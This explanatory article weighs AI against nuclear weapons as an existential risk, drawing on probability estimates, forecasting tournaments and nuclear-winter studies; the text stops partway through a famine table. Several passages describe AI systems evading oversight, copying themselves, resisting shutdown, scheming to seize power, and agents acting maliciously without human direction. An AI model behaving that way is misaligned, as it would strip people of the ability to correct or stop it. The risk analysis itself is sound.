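# Why AI is ranked above nuclear weapons as an existential risk, and whether the ranking is consistent

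## What is claimed when AI is ranked above nuclear weapons?

Many of the researchers, philosophers and company heads who worry about human survival rank artificial intelligence (AI) as the greatest danger, well above nuclear war. Critics find this inconsistent because the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with nuclear weapons in 1945 and thousands more are ready for use today, while AI has no such record of destruction.

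The dispute is hard to follow without some vocabulary, because two people who call AI "more dangerous" may have different disasters in mind.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, imagines a totalitarian government that lasts forever because its AI surveillance is so thorough that opponents could never regroup. Most people might live on in that case. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, here at least a tenth (more than 800 million people today), without necessarily ending it. A nuclear war that killed a billion people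 and left much of the southern hemisphere intact would qualify.

The choice among these terms can determine the ranking before anyone looks at evidence. Suppose a war killed four billion people and the survivors rebuilt over the next two centuries. It would be the worst event in human history, but it would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe. Two people who agreed on every fact about the war could still rank it very differently if they used different terms.

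Writers often use terms for different outcomes interchangeably. Lacey's *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, a report on a seminar at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, presents Ord's overall estimate for the next century as a chance of human extinction, but in Ord's own book, *The Precipice*, the figure covers existential catastrophe of every kind. People in AI companies also speak of "p(doom)", their personal guess at the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

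### Nuclear weapons and the people who can order their use

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, and a hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones. The United States dropped a nuclear weapon on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of how many people died by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to about 210,000. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

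Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from a world total of more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. About 9,745 of the warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the others are retired American and Russian weapons awaiting dismantling. About 4,012 are deployed with missiles and aircraft, including between 2,100 and 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83 percent of the stockpiled warheads. China is third with around 620, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*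 (2026), and North Korea may have assembled about 60.

These counts are less exact than they look. Kristensen and Korda estimate them mainly from what they can observe of each state's forces and from how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. They also had official American and Russian declarations until the New START treaty expired in February 2026.

The US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The system was designed for speed during the Cold War. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and some analysts think a president who wanted to retaliate before it landed would have less than ten minutes to decide. The leaders of France and North Korea can also give the order alone, according to the Union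 of Concerned Scientists' *Senate Committee Hearing on Presidential Nuclear Strike Authority* (2017). By contrast, the same organisation's survey, *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), reports that a council in Pakistan has to reach consensus and that Russia appears to have designed its procedure so that no single person can launch. Outsiders know little about China's arrangements.

The authority to order a nuclear launch is separate from the ability to carry it out. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) stresses that in most nuclear states, if not all, the people who can physically launch the weapons rank far below the leader, and that a "two-person rule" commonly prevents any of them from acting alone. A launch therefore requires a decision at the top and the cooperation of several people further down. Those who rank AI higher place great weight on the fact that a warhead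 does nothing until people act.

### AI exceptionalism

AI exceptionalism is the view that AI needs more caution than other technologies. People who hold it are often enthusiastic about technology in general. Buterin, for example, writes that "the benefits of technology are really friggin massive", points to a century of rising life expectancy, and admits to unease about any argument for slowing progress. Yet he devotes a section of the essay to the thesis that AI is "fundamentally different from other tech" because it is a new type of mind, one that may overtake human faculties. He compares its arrival to humans surpassing monkeys, and thinks that people who liken it to the printing press or the aeroplane have put it in the wrong class.

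Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reached a similar view. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) writes, "I've always been fascinated by technology", and says of his fear, "I came to this view reluctantly." He describes present AI systems as strange creatures that people would rather believe are a pile of clothes on a chair.

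The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote a manifesto for the opposite temperament. *The techno-optimist's fallacy*, an essay in the newsletter Slow Boring, cites it as proof that some people believe it is never a good idea to worry about a new technology. The essay is right that technology's good average record leaves room for exceptions, but exceptionalists still have to show that AI is one of them.

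When AI exceptionalists rank AI above "nuclear", they mean nuclear weapons, not nuclear power. A commercial reactor can't detonate like a bomb because its uranium contains far too little of the explosive isotope. Many AI exceptionalists want more reactors, and some cite nuclear power as a technology that society has feared too much.

### Misuse and loss of control

The word "AI" covers two broad dangers. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. Loss of control is when AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. In the scenarios Axios collected, a system either evades oversight, copies itself to other computers and resists shutdown, or helps build much stronger successors before anyone understands them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity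 to lose control. Axios adds, however, that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have since acted maliciously and without human direction in ways that resemble the feared scenario on a small scale.

Most of those who rank AI above nuclear weapons have loss of control in mind. Michael Nielsen thinks this focus has done harm, because people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. If Nielsen is right, AI differs less from nuclear weapons, since a person who misuses it chooses to do harm, much as a leader chooses to launch.

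The two dangers can also overlap. Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many of the systems states use to command their nuclear forces, though its role so far is usually assumed to be limited to supporting work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring. A nuclear war that began with an AI system's false alarm would count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one.

### Three claims that people run together

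The mildest version of the comparison is that AI is as serious a danger as nuclear war. The best-known statement of this view is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories want the world to make preventing extinction by AI a global priority "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with professors who study nuclear technology. No leader of Meta had signed.

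The signatories of this sentence placed AI "alongside" nuclear war, not above it, though people sometimes cite the sentence as though they had put AI first. "Alongside" concerns priority rather than probability, so people could sign in good conscience whichever risk they thought more likely to kill. The sentence does use the word "extinction" only for AI. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, cited the handling of nuclear weapons as an encouraging example, saying that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and should put the same effort into AI.

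A stronger claim is that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Ord holds a similar view. He regards AI that does not share human aims as the greatest existential risk and puts nuclear war far lower. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and founder of the company AMI Labs, seems to disagree. Axios quotes him as calling an AI doomsday "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". But he and Ord may disagree less than they appear to, because LeCun may mean a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions rather than everyone. Such a war could be more likely than an AI doomsday even if nuclear war is less likely than AI to cause extinction. Comparing the chance that a nuclear war happens with the chance that AI kills everyone therefore does not show which is more likely to cause extinction.

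There is also a priority claim, that AI deserves more money and attention than nuclear weapons do. It doesn't follow from the likelihood claim, because the size of a danger doesn't determine how much good an extra dollar would do. Suppose one danger has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and another has a 1 percent chance. If a billion dollars would lower the first chance by a hundredth of a percentage point or the second by a tenth of a point, the money would do ten times as much good spent on the smaller danger. But money could do more good on the larger danger if hardly anyone is working on it and cheap improvements are still available.

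Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made an extreme form of the priority claim in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He urged governments to treat the prevention of extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He added that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large AI training runs, the computations that produce new models. This goes beyond deciding which danger should get more funding, because Yudkowsky would accept more nuclear risk in order to reduce the risk from AI. Anyone who did that would need to be very sure of the likelihood claim.

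The most widely read recent statement of the ranking is a strong claim about likelihood. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Taken literally, this ranks AI above keeping some two thousand nuclear warheads on high alert. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) records the replies of two senior colleagues. Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance above one in ten within a decade. Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which widens the claim from extinction to something like existential catastrophe.

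Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his complaint that both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. He said he was afraid because AI was progressing so quickly. The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reproduces posts in which he predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Critics of the AI companies suspect that such talk inflates the companies' value. That suspicion is weak in Coxon's case because he left two months before his shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But his sincerity is not evidence about nuclear war, and his expertise covers only AI.

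Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* objects that a list of dangerous human activities would have to include a current war in which one side has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. The objection succeeds if "danger" is read loosely, since Russia's war in Ukraine is killing people now and could turn nuclear. To answer the claim about extinction, someone would also have to show that a nuclear war could kill everybody.

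People who make the likelihood claim give three main reasons. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas an AI that turned against humanity might leave none. An AI system, unlike a warhead, may pursue a goal of its own and find ways around the people who try to stop it. Arms control and deterrence, which prevents an attack by making retaliation credible, have held since 1945, and AI has no equivalent with a comparable record.

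## What probabilities do people give to the two dangers?

The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, meaning AI that does not share human aims. His estimate for all sources of risk together was about 1 in 6. AI makes up more than half of that total, and nuclear war less than a hundredth.

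### What Ord's estimates measure

Ord's figures cover all existential catastrophes, including those that don't cause extinction. An AI that took permanent control could count toward his 1 in 10 even if it killed nobody. A nuclear war would not count toward his 1 in 1,000 if the survivors could rebuild.

He means the numbers to show only the right order of magnitude, and warns that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Even if the true figure for nuclear war were three times higher and the true figure for AI three times lower, AI would still be about eleven times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

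That margin of error may be too narrow, though. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher who posts as MichaelA finds a factor of three surprisingly small for events of this kind, and thinks uncertainty of orders of magnitude may be reasonable even after years of study. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI could be a hundred times too high, which would bring it level with his estimate for nuclear war. It can't be a hundred times too low, because a probability can't exceed 1.

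MichaelA also points out that Ord never defines exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. Ord focuses on a system that schemes to seize power, but the term might also cover a system that tries to follow its instructions and makes a catastrophic mistake, one that obeys a tyrant, or one that destabilizes nuclear strategy as a side effect of its normal work. If Ord left some of these out, his figure for AI as a whole should be higher than 1 in 10.

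In February 2024 Ord reviewed the estimates in a talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers, because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had "moved that far". But he did say which way they were moving, and he thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START had two years left with no successor in sight, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field. Ord had kept his nuclear estimate low partly because nobody knew of a scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction, but he now thought the arsenals would probably grow.

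Ord saw both good and bad changes in AI. Governments had begun to pay attention, but companies were racing one another. The leading systems had shifted from programs that learned to beat opponents at games to language models, which are not agents by nature, so the scenario at the centre of his book did not directly apply to them. This is less reassuring now because AI companies have since made powerful agents out of language models, as Ord expected would be possible.

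### The 2022 tournament

One author's estimates may depend heavily on temperament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, asked 169 people about both dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The other 80 were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, or in existential risk generally.

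Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later debated with members of the other group. Teams wrote up the reasons for high and low forecasts, and everyone could revise their answers until October 31. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions.

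Rewarding accuracy was difficult because no one would survive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says that it used a method called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. The closer their predictions were to those answers, the better they scored. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

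"Extinction" in the tournament meant the death of everyone or a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period within that period. The nuclear questions were about "incidents involving nuclear weapons". The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* explains that this phrase was meant to include terrorist attacks as well as wars. The table gives the median answers of AI experts on AI and of nuclear experts on nuclear weapons.

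| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| A tenth of humanity killed by AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
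| A tenth of humanity killed by AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| A tenth of humanity killed by nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| A tenth of humanity killed by nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

Superforecasters and experts both thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100. They disagreed about which was more likely to cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity. The experts gave AI a 12 percent chance of causing one and nuclear weapons 8 percent. The superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe.

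Those two opinions fit together if an AI catastrophe is much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests, roughly, that they expected about 18 percent of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and under 2 percent of nuclear ones. Several forecasters observed that a war between great powers would mostly strike the northern hemisphere and would spare people on the Arctic tundra or on remote Pacific islands. Some similarly argued that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others answered that an AI might use up resources that people need to survive, or change the planet until humans could no longer live on it, and that living somewhere remote would not protect people from either.

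For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons ten times the probability they gave AI, and the experts' median probabilities for the two were equal. AI ranks higher only over longer periods. Jacob Coxon says that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that no other human activity is as dangerous. The tournament's forecasts don't support that comparison, but the participants finished forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

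The institute also asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, or 100 new researchers, and both assigned the largest share to AI. But in the survey after the tournament, when asked to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything on these dangers, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the most and AI the second most. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded at the margin even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more in total.

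### How large the gap is

Ord puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent from AI and 0.1 percent from nuclear weapons, a ratio of 100 to 1. The superforecasters' median estimates to 2100 are 0.38 percent and 0.074 percent, and the experts' are 3 percent and 0.55 percent, both ratios of about 5 to 1. All three rank AI first, but Ord's ratio is roughly twenty times as large as the other two.

Ord and the superforecasters differ almost entirely on AI. Their nuclear figure of 0.074 percent is close to his 0.1 percent, but their AI figure is about 26 times lower than his. Part of the AI gap arises because Ord counts a permanent AI dictatorship over a living population, while the tournament counted only deaths, and because his period is about twenty years longer. The experts also put AI risk at 5 times nuclear risk, in their case because they were less worried than Ord about AI and more worried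 about nuclear weapons. Their 0.55 percent for nuclear extinction is over five times Ord's figure, although his category is broader. Vasco Grilo's published estimate of nuclear extinction risk is far below all of these, and using it would raise every ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk.

The experts' ratio is less trustworthy than the superforecasters'. It divides the median of 29 AI experts by the median of 13 nuclear experts, so it compares two sets of people as well as two dangers. Specialists may rate their own subject as more dangerous than outsiders do. Experts from other fields gave nuclear extinction a probability of 0.19 percent, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure, though a small group of general existential-risk experts gave 0.7 percent, higher than both. Among superforecasters, 88 people answered each question, so their ratio reflects how one group saw both dangers. Even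 so, it is a ratio of two medians and need not match the ratio between any one person's estimates.

The experts' estimates were seven to eight times the superforecasters' for both dangers. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks too. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to give high or low numbers. It can help to compare ratios as well as levels, because this tendency raises or lowers both estimates and mostly cancels out when one is divided by the other.

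Readers who commented on the announcement noted that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9 percent of superforecasters. Ord helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters, and those who stayed for months of argument about existential risk may have been those who already took it seriously. So the experts' agreement with Ord that AI comes first is not fully independent evidence that he was right.

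### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* to study global threats to health named 17 threats. It singled out two that could cause extinction this century: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the commission's co-chair, Natalia Kanem, as saying that both carry a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century".

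The commission chose its two dangers partly by ruling out others. Dockrill (2026) explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commission set aside asteroids and supervolcanoes because both are so unlikely to strike before 2100. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in living things, because nobody has created any and it is too early to quantify the danger. The other 15 threats, including smoking, obesity and natural pandemics, qualified under a different test because each could take away more than a billion years of healthy life that better policy could save.

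The commission had no history of extinctions from which to model the two gravest threats, so it turned to expert opinion and superforecasters. According to Anderson, its figures for extinction from AI, 0.4 percent from superforecasters and 3 percent from AI experts, both come from the 2022 tournament. Citing the commission and the tournament as separate estimates therefore counts the same people twice. The judgments were also four years old when the report appeared.

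The forecasts also fit the commission's category badly. "Malicious AI" refers to misuse, but the institute had asked how likely AI was to cause extinction by any route. Its forecasters discussed cases of loss of control, in which systems might act first to prevent their own shutdown or fight one another for resources. The 3 percent is therefore not a forecast of misuse alone. Loss of control has no separate entry among the commission's 17 threats. The list thus supports the view that AI and nuclear war belong in the same class of danger, but it is poor evidence on loss of control, the danger that most people who rank AI first have in mind.

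### Hubinger, LeCun and other individuals

Some people inside AI companies give far higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), gave a figure of more than 10 percent for the next decade alone. As Anderson notes, that is over three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century. The gap is wider over more similar periods, since those experts gave only 1.1 percent for the 28 years to 2050. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes other than extinction. Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 percent.

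None of these statements includes a probability for nuclear war, so they can't be used on their own to compare the two risks. Hubinger's 10 percent is more than eighty times the nuclear experts' 0.12 percent for extinction by 2050, which would put the ratio close to Ord's. This comparison gives only some sense of scale, because it combines one man's estimate from 2026 with the median estimate of thirteen other people from 2022.

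Yann LeCun thinks a nuclear holocaust is likelier than an AI doomsday, but he gives no numbers. If he means a war that kills hundreds of millions, the superforecasters' medians are consistent with his ranking, at 4 percent for such a war and 0.38 percent for extinction from AI. If he means that nuclear weapons are likelier than AI to kill everyone, he disagrees with the median forecasts of both tournament groups. Hubinger and LeCun both know a great deal about how AI systems work, so technical knowledge of AI evidently does not settle how the two dangers should be ranked.

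### How the tournament's forecasts have held up

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that result and three benchmarks of language models' knowledge, mathematics and reading, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

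The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people's forecasts were and how likely they thought a long-term disaster was, so its results don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend, and neither rule is much help in predicting an event that would happen only once.

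The errors about AI's speed still matter because the participants had said how much that speed would change their forecasts. After the tournament, the institute asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Among those who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent for superforecasters and from 2 percent to 6 percent for AI experts. A superforecaster who has since become confident that AGI is coming should, by the group's own reasoning, put the risk near 1 percent. If the nuclear figure stayed the same, the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk would be around 13 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. But the nuclear figure might change too, because participants were unsure how advanced AI would affect nuclear risk, and nobody asked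 them for a nuclear forecast on the same assumption.

Forecasters who best predicted other people's answers, a measure called reciprocal scoring, tended to give lower estimates for every danger. In the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088 percent. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24 percent. Hadshar treats this result with caution because the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, and they are a small social circle who have often discussed forecasts together. Their scores may have little to do with how well they can forecast events as far ahead as 2100.

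*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that after months of argument neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. A separate survey, *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, shows a similar split, with nuclear experts putting the overall risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 5 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent.

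### Probabilities without past cases

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, two of whom were among the tournament's organisers, had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject. Feedback on accuracy arrives slowly, and it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant ones. A weather forecaster who says "10 percent" thousands of times can check whether it rained on a tenth of those days. Ord's 1 in 10 is about an event that can't be repeated, so it can only express how confident he is.

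Forecasters of nuclear risk at least have a historical record to start from, but it rules out very little about the rest of the century. Most took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years. Some of those who started from zero applied the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut. If something has not happened in *n* years, the record is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly probability as high as 3/*n*. Here that upper limit is 3/77, or 3.9 percent a year, which compounds to about 95 percent over the 78 years to 2100. The forecasters' estimates of 4 and 8 percent therefore have to come mostly from judgment about leaders, crises and near misses.

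There is no safety record for AI that forecasters could rely on, even mistakenly, because nobody has lived alongside AI systems more capable than humans. Some forecasters instead estimate the probability of each step towards disaster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar sets beside the tournament's, gave a 65 percent chance that building AI systems of the dangerous kind becomes possible and affordable by 2070. He gave an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build them, a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to make than versions that would seek power, and a 65 percent chance that some of the systems would then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Multiplying these gives about 14 percent, and further steps lower his estimate of existential catastrophe to 5 percent.

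Anyone using the method has to say what must go wrong, and critics can dispute a single step. But the result is sensitive to small changes. Taking ten percentage points off each of those four numbers cuts the 14 percent by more than half, and few people could justify choosing 65 percent over 55. For comparison, Hadshar lists estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI that range from Ord's 10 percent down to 0.0005 percent. The lowest, from a writer named Fodor, is 20,000 times smaller than Ord's and would put AI far below nuclear weapons.

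Estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. In a comment on the institute's announcement, an employee guessed that this would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but even a thousandth of the effect would be enough to create or erase the gap between Ord and the superforecasters.

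These estimates are too rough for the third decimal place in a figure like 0.074 percent to mean anything. They are more useful for showing where people disagree. The experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe and more than seven times as high for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have differed less about whether a nuclear war will happen than about nuclear winter, the cooling and failed harvests that could follow when soot from burning cities reaches the stratosphere. Physical models of smoke, sunlight and food can address how many people would survive a nuclear winter in a way that no poll of forecasters can.

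## Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

In 1942, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and others at a seminar in Berkeley considered whether an atomic explosion could end human life by starting a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that might spread through the whole atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was virtually impossible. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes later fears about drifting fallout in the 1950s, the loss of the ozone layer in the 1970s, and nuclear winter from 1983. James Scouras, who works at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, thinks a nuclear war could kill billions of people and set civilization back by centuries, but he sees "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth.

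### Blast and fire

A nuclear explosion burns people and starts fires kilometres away, and its shock wave collapses buildings on the people inside. In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Jeffrey Ladish deliberately overestimates how much land nuclear weapons could flatten. A one-megaton weapon, equivalent to a million tonnes of TNT, would knock down most houses over about 155 square kilometres. Ladish assumes that all of the roughly 14,000 warheads that existed when he wrote had this yield, and that everyone in the flattened areas would die. Together the warheads would flatten 2.17 million square kilometres, about 250 times the area of metropolitan New York.

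He compares this with 10.2 million square kilometres of urban land, but that figure is wrong because he took 2 percent of the earth's whole surface, including the oceans. Two percent of the land is only about 3 million square kilometres. His conclusion still holds because the yield he used is also much too high. He thinks the real average is probably closer to 100 kilotons, a tenth of a megaton. A weapon of that size flattens about 33 square kilometres, since the area grows more slowly than the yield. Fourteen thousand of them would flatten less than half a million square kilometres, around a sixth of the corrected urban area. More than a billion people also live in the countryside, and a nuclear state aims at its enemies, not at every city in the world.

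A 2022 study of nuclear famine by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues also counts the direct deaths. In the largest war it models, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The explosions kill 360 million people, roughly one person in twenty, which is below the one in ten that defines a global catastrophe.

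### Fallout

A nuclear weapon that explodes near the ground lifts soil and debris into its cloud. They mix with radioactive material there and drift down with the wind as fallout, much of which lands within a day. A dose of about 400 rads kills half the people who receive it. Ladish estimates that a one-megaton explosion at ground level would expose about 8,000 square kilometres to at least 100 rads an hour, so anyone who stayed outdoors there would probably die. Multiplying that area by 14,000 weapons gives 112 million square kilometres, or three-quarters of all land. Ladish concedes that such an arsenal might, in principle, cover every inhabited place with fallout.

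If the area shrinks roughly in proportion to the yield, it would be nearer 8 percent of the land with 100-kiloton weapons. Most explosions over cities would also produce little local fallout, because armed forces prefer to detonate weapons high above a city, where the blast reaches further. They generally reserve ground bursts for hardened targets such as missile silos. Wind spreads fallout very unevenly, so some districts would escape it even in a country under heavy attack.

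Fallout also weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls by a factor of ten whenever the time since the explosion grows sevenfold. A place with 100 rads an hour after one hour has 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. People behind enough earth or concrete could stay sheltered while the radiation was most intense, and Ladish notes that they could dig a usable shelter in a day or two with a shovel and some boards.

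Fallout that rises high enough to cross the equator usually comes down after its most dangerous period is over. The physics therefore doesn't support the ending of Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which fallout drifts south and kills the last survivors in Melbourne. Attacks on nuclear power stations would release longer-lived material, but Ladish estimates that it would travel several hundred kilometres at most.

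### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter could kill people in countries that no weapon or fallout reached. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, explains how this could happen.

Nuclear explosions over a city would start many fires, which can merge into a firestorm if the buildings contain enough fuel and the wind is light. A column of hot air then rises over the city and pulls in air from every side, as happened in Hiroshima. The amount of soot produced depends on how much fuel each square metre of the city contains, how much of it burns, and how much of the burned material turns into soot.

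The height soot reaches matters as much as its quantity. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow wash soot out fairly quickly. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot can also rise after it enters the atmosphere, because the dark particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) calculated that the amount of soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to drop to 37 percent of its starting level. Earlier studies put this at 4 to 6.5 years.

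The sun heated smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, lifting it high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. This supports the idea that smoke lifts itself, but those fires sent up no more than 20,000 tonnes of soot, compared with 5 million tonnes in the smallest war in the famine study.

Soot that spreads around the world blocks sunlight and cools the ground. Xia's team fed the results of a climate model into models of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and of ocean fishing. They worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war, assuming that stored food had run out and international food trade had stopped. The first five rows of the table are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is the war among the great powers. The study used the world of 2010, with 6.7 billion people.

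| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads and yield | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
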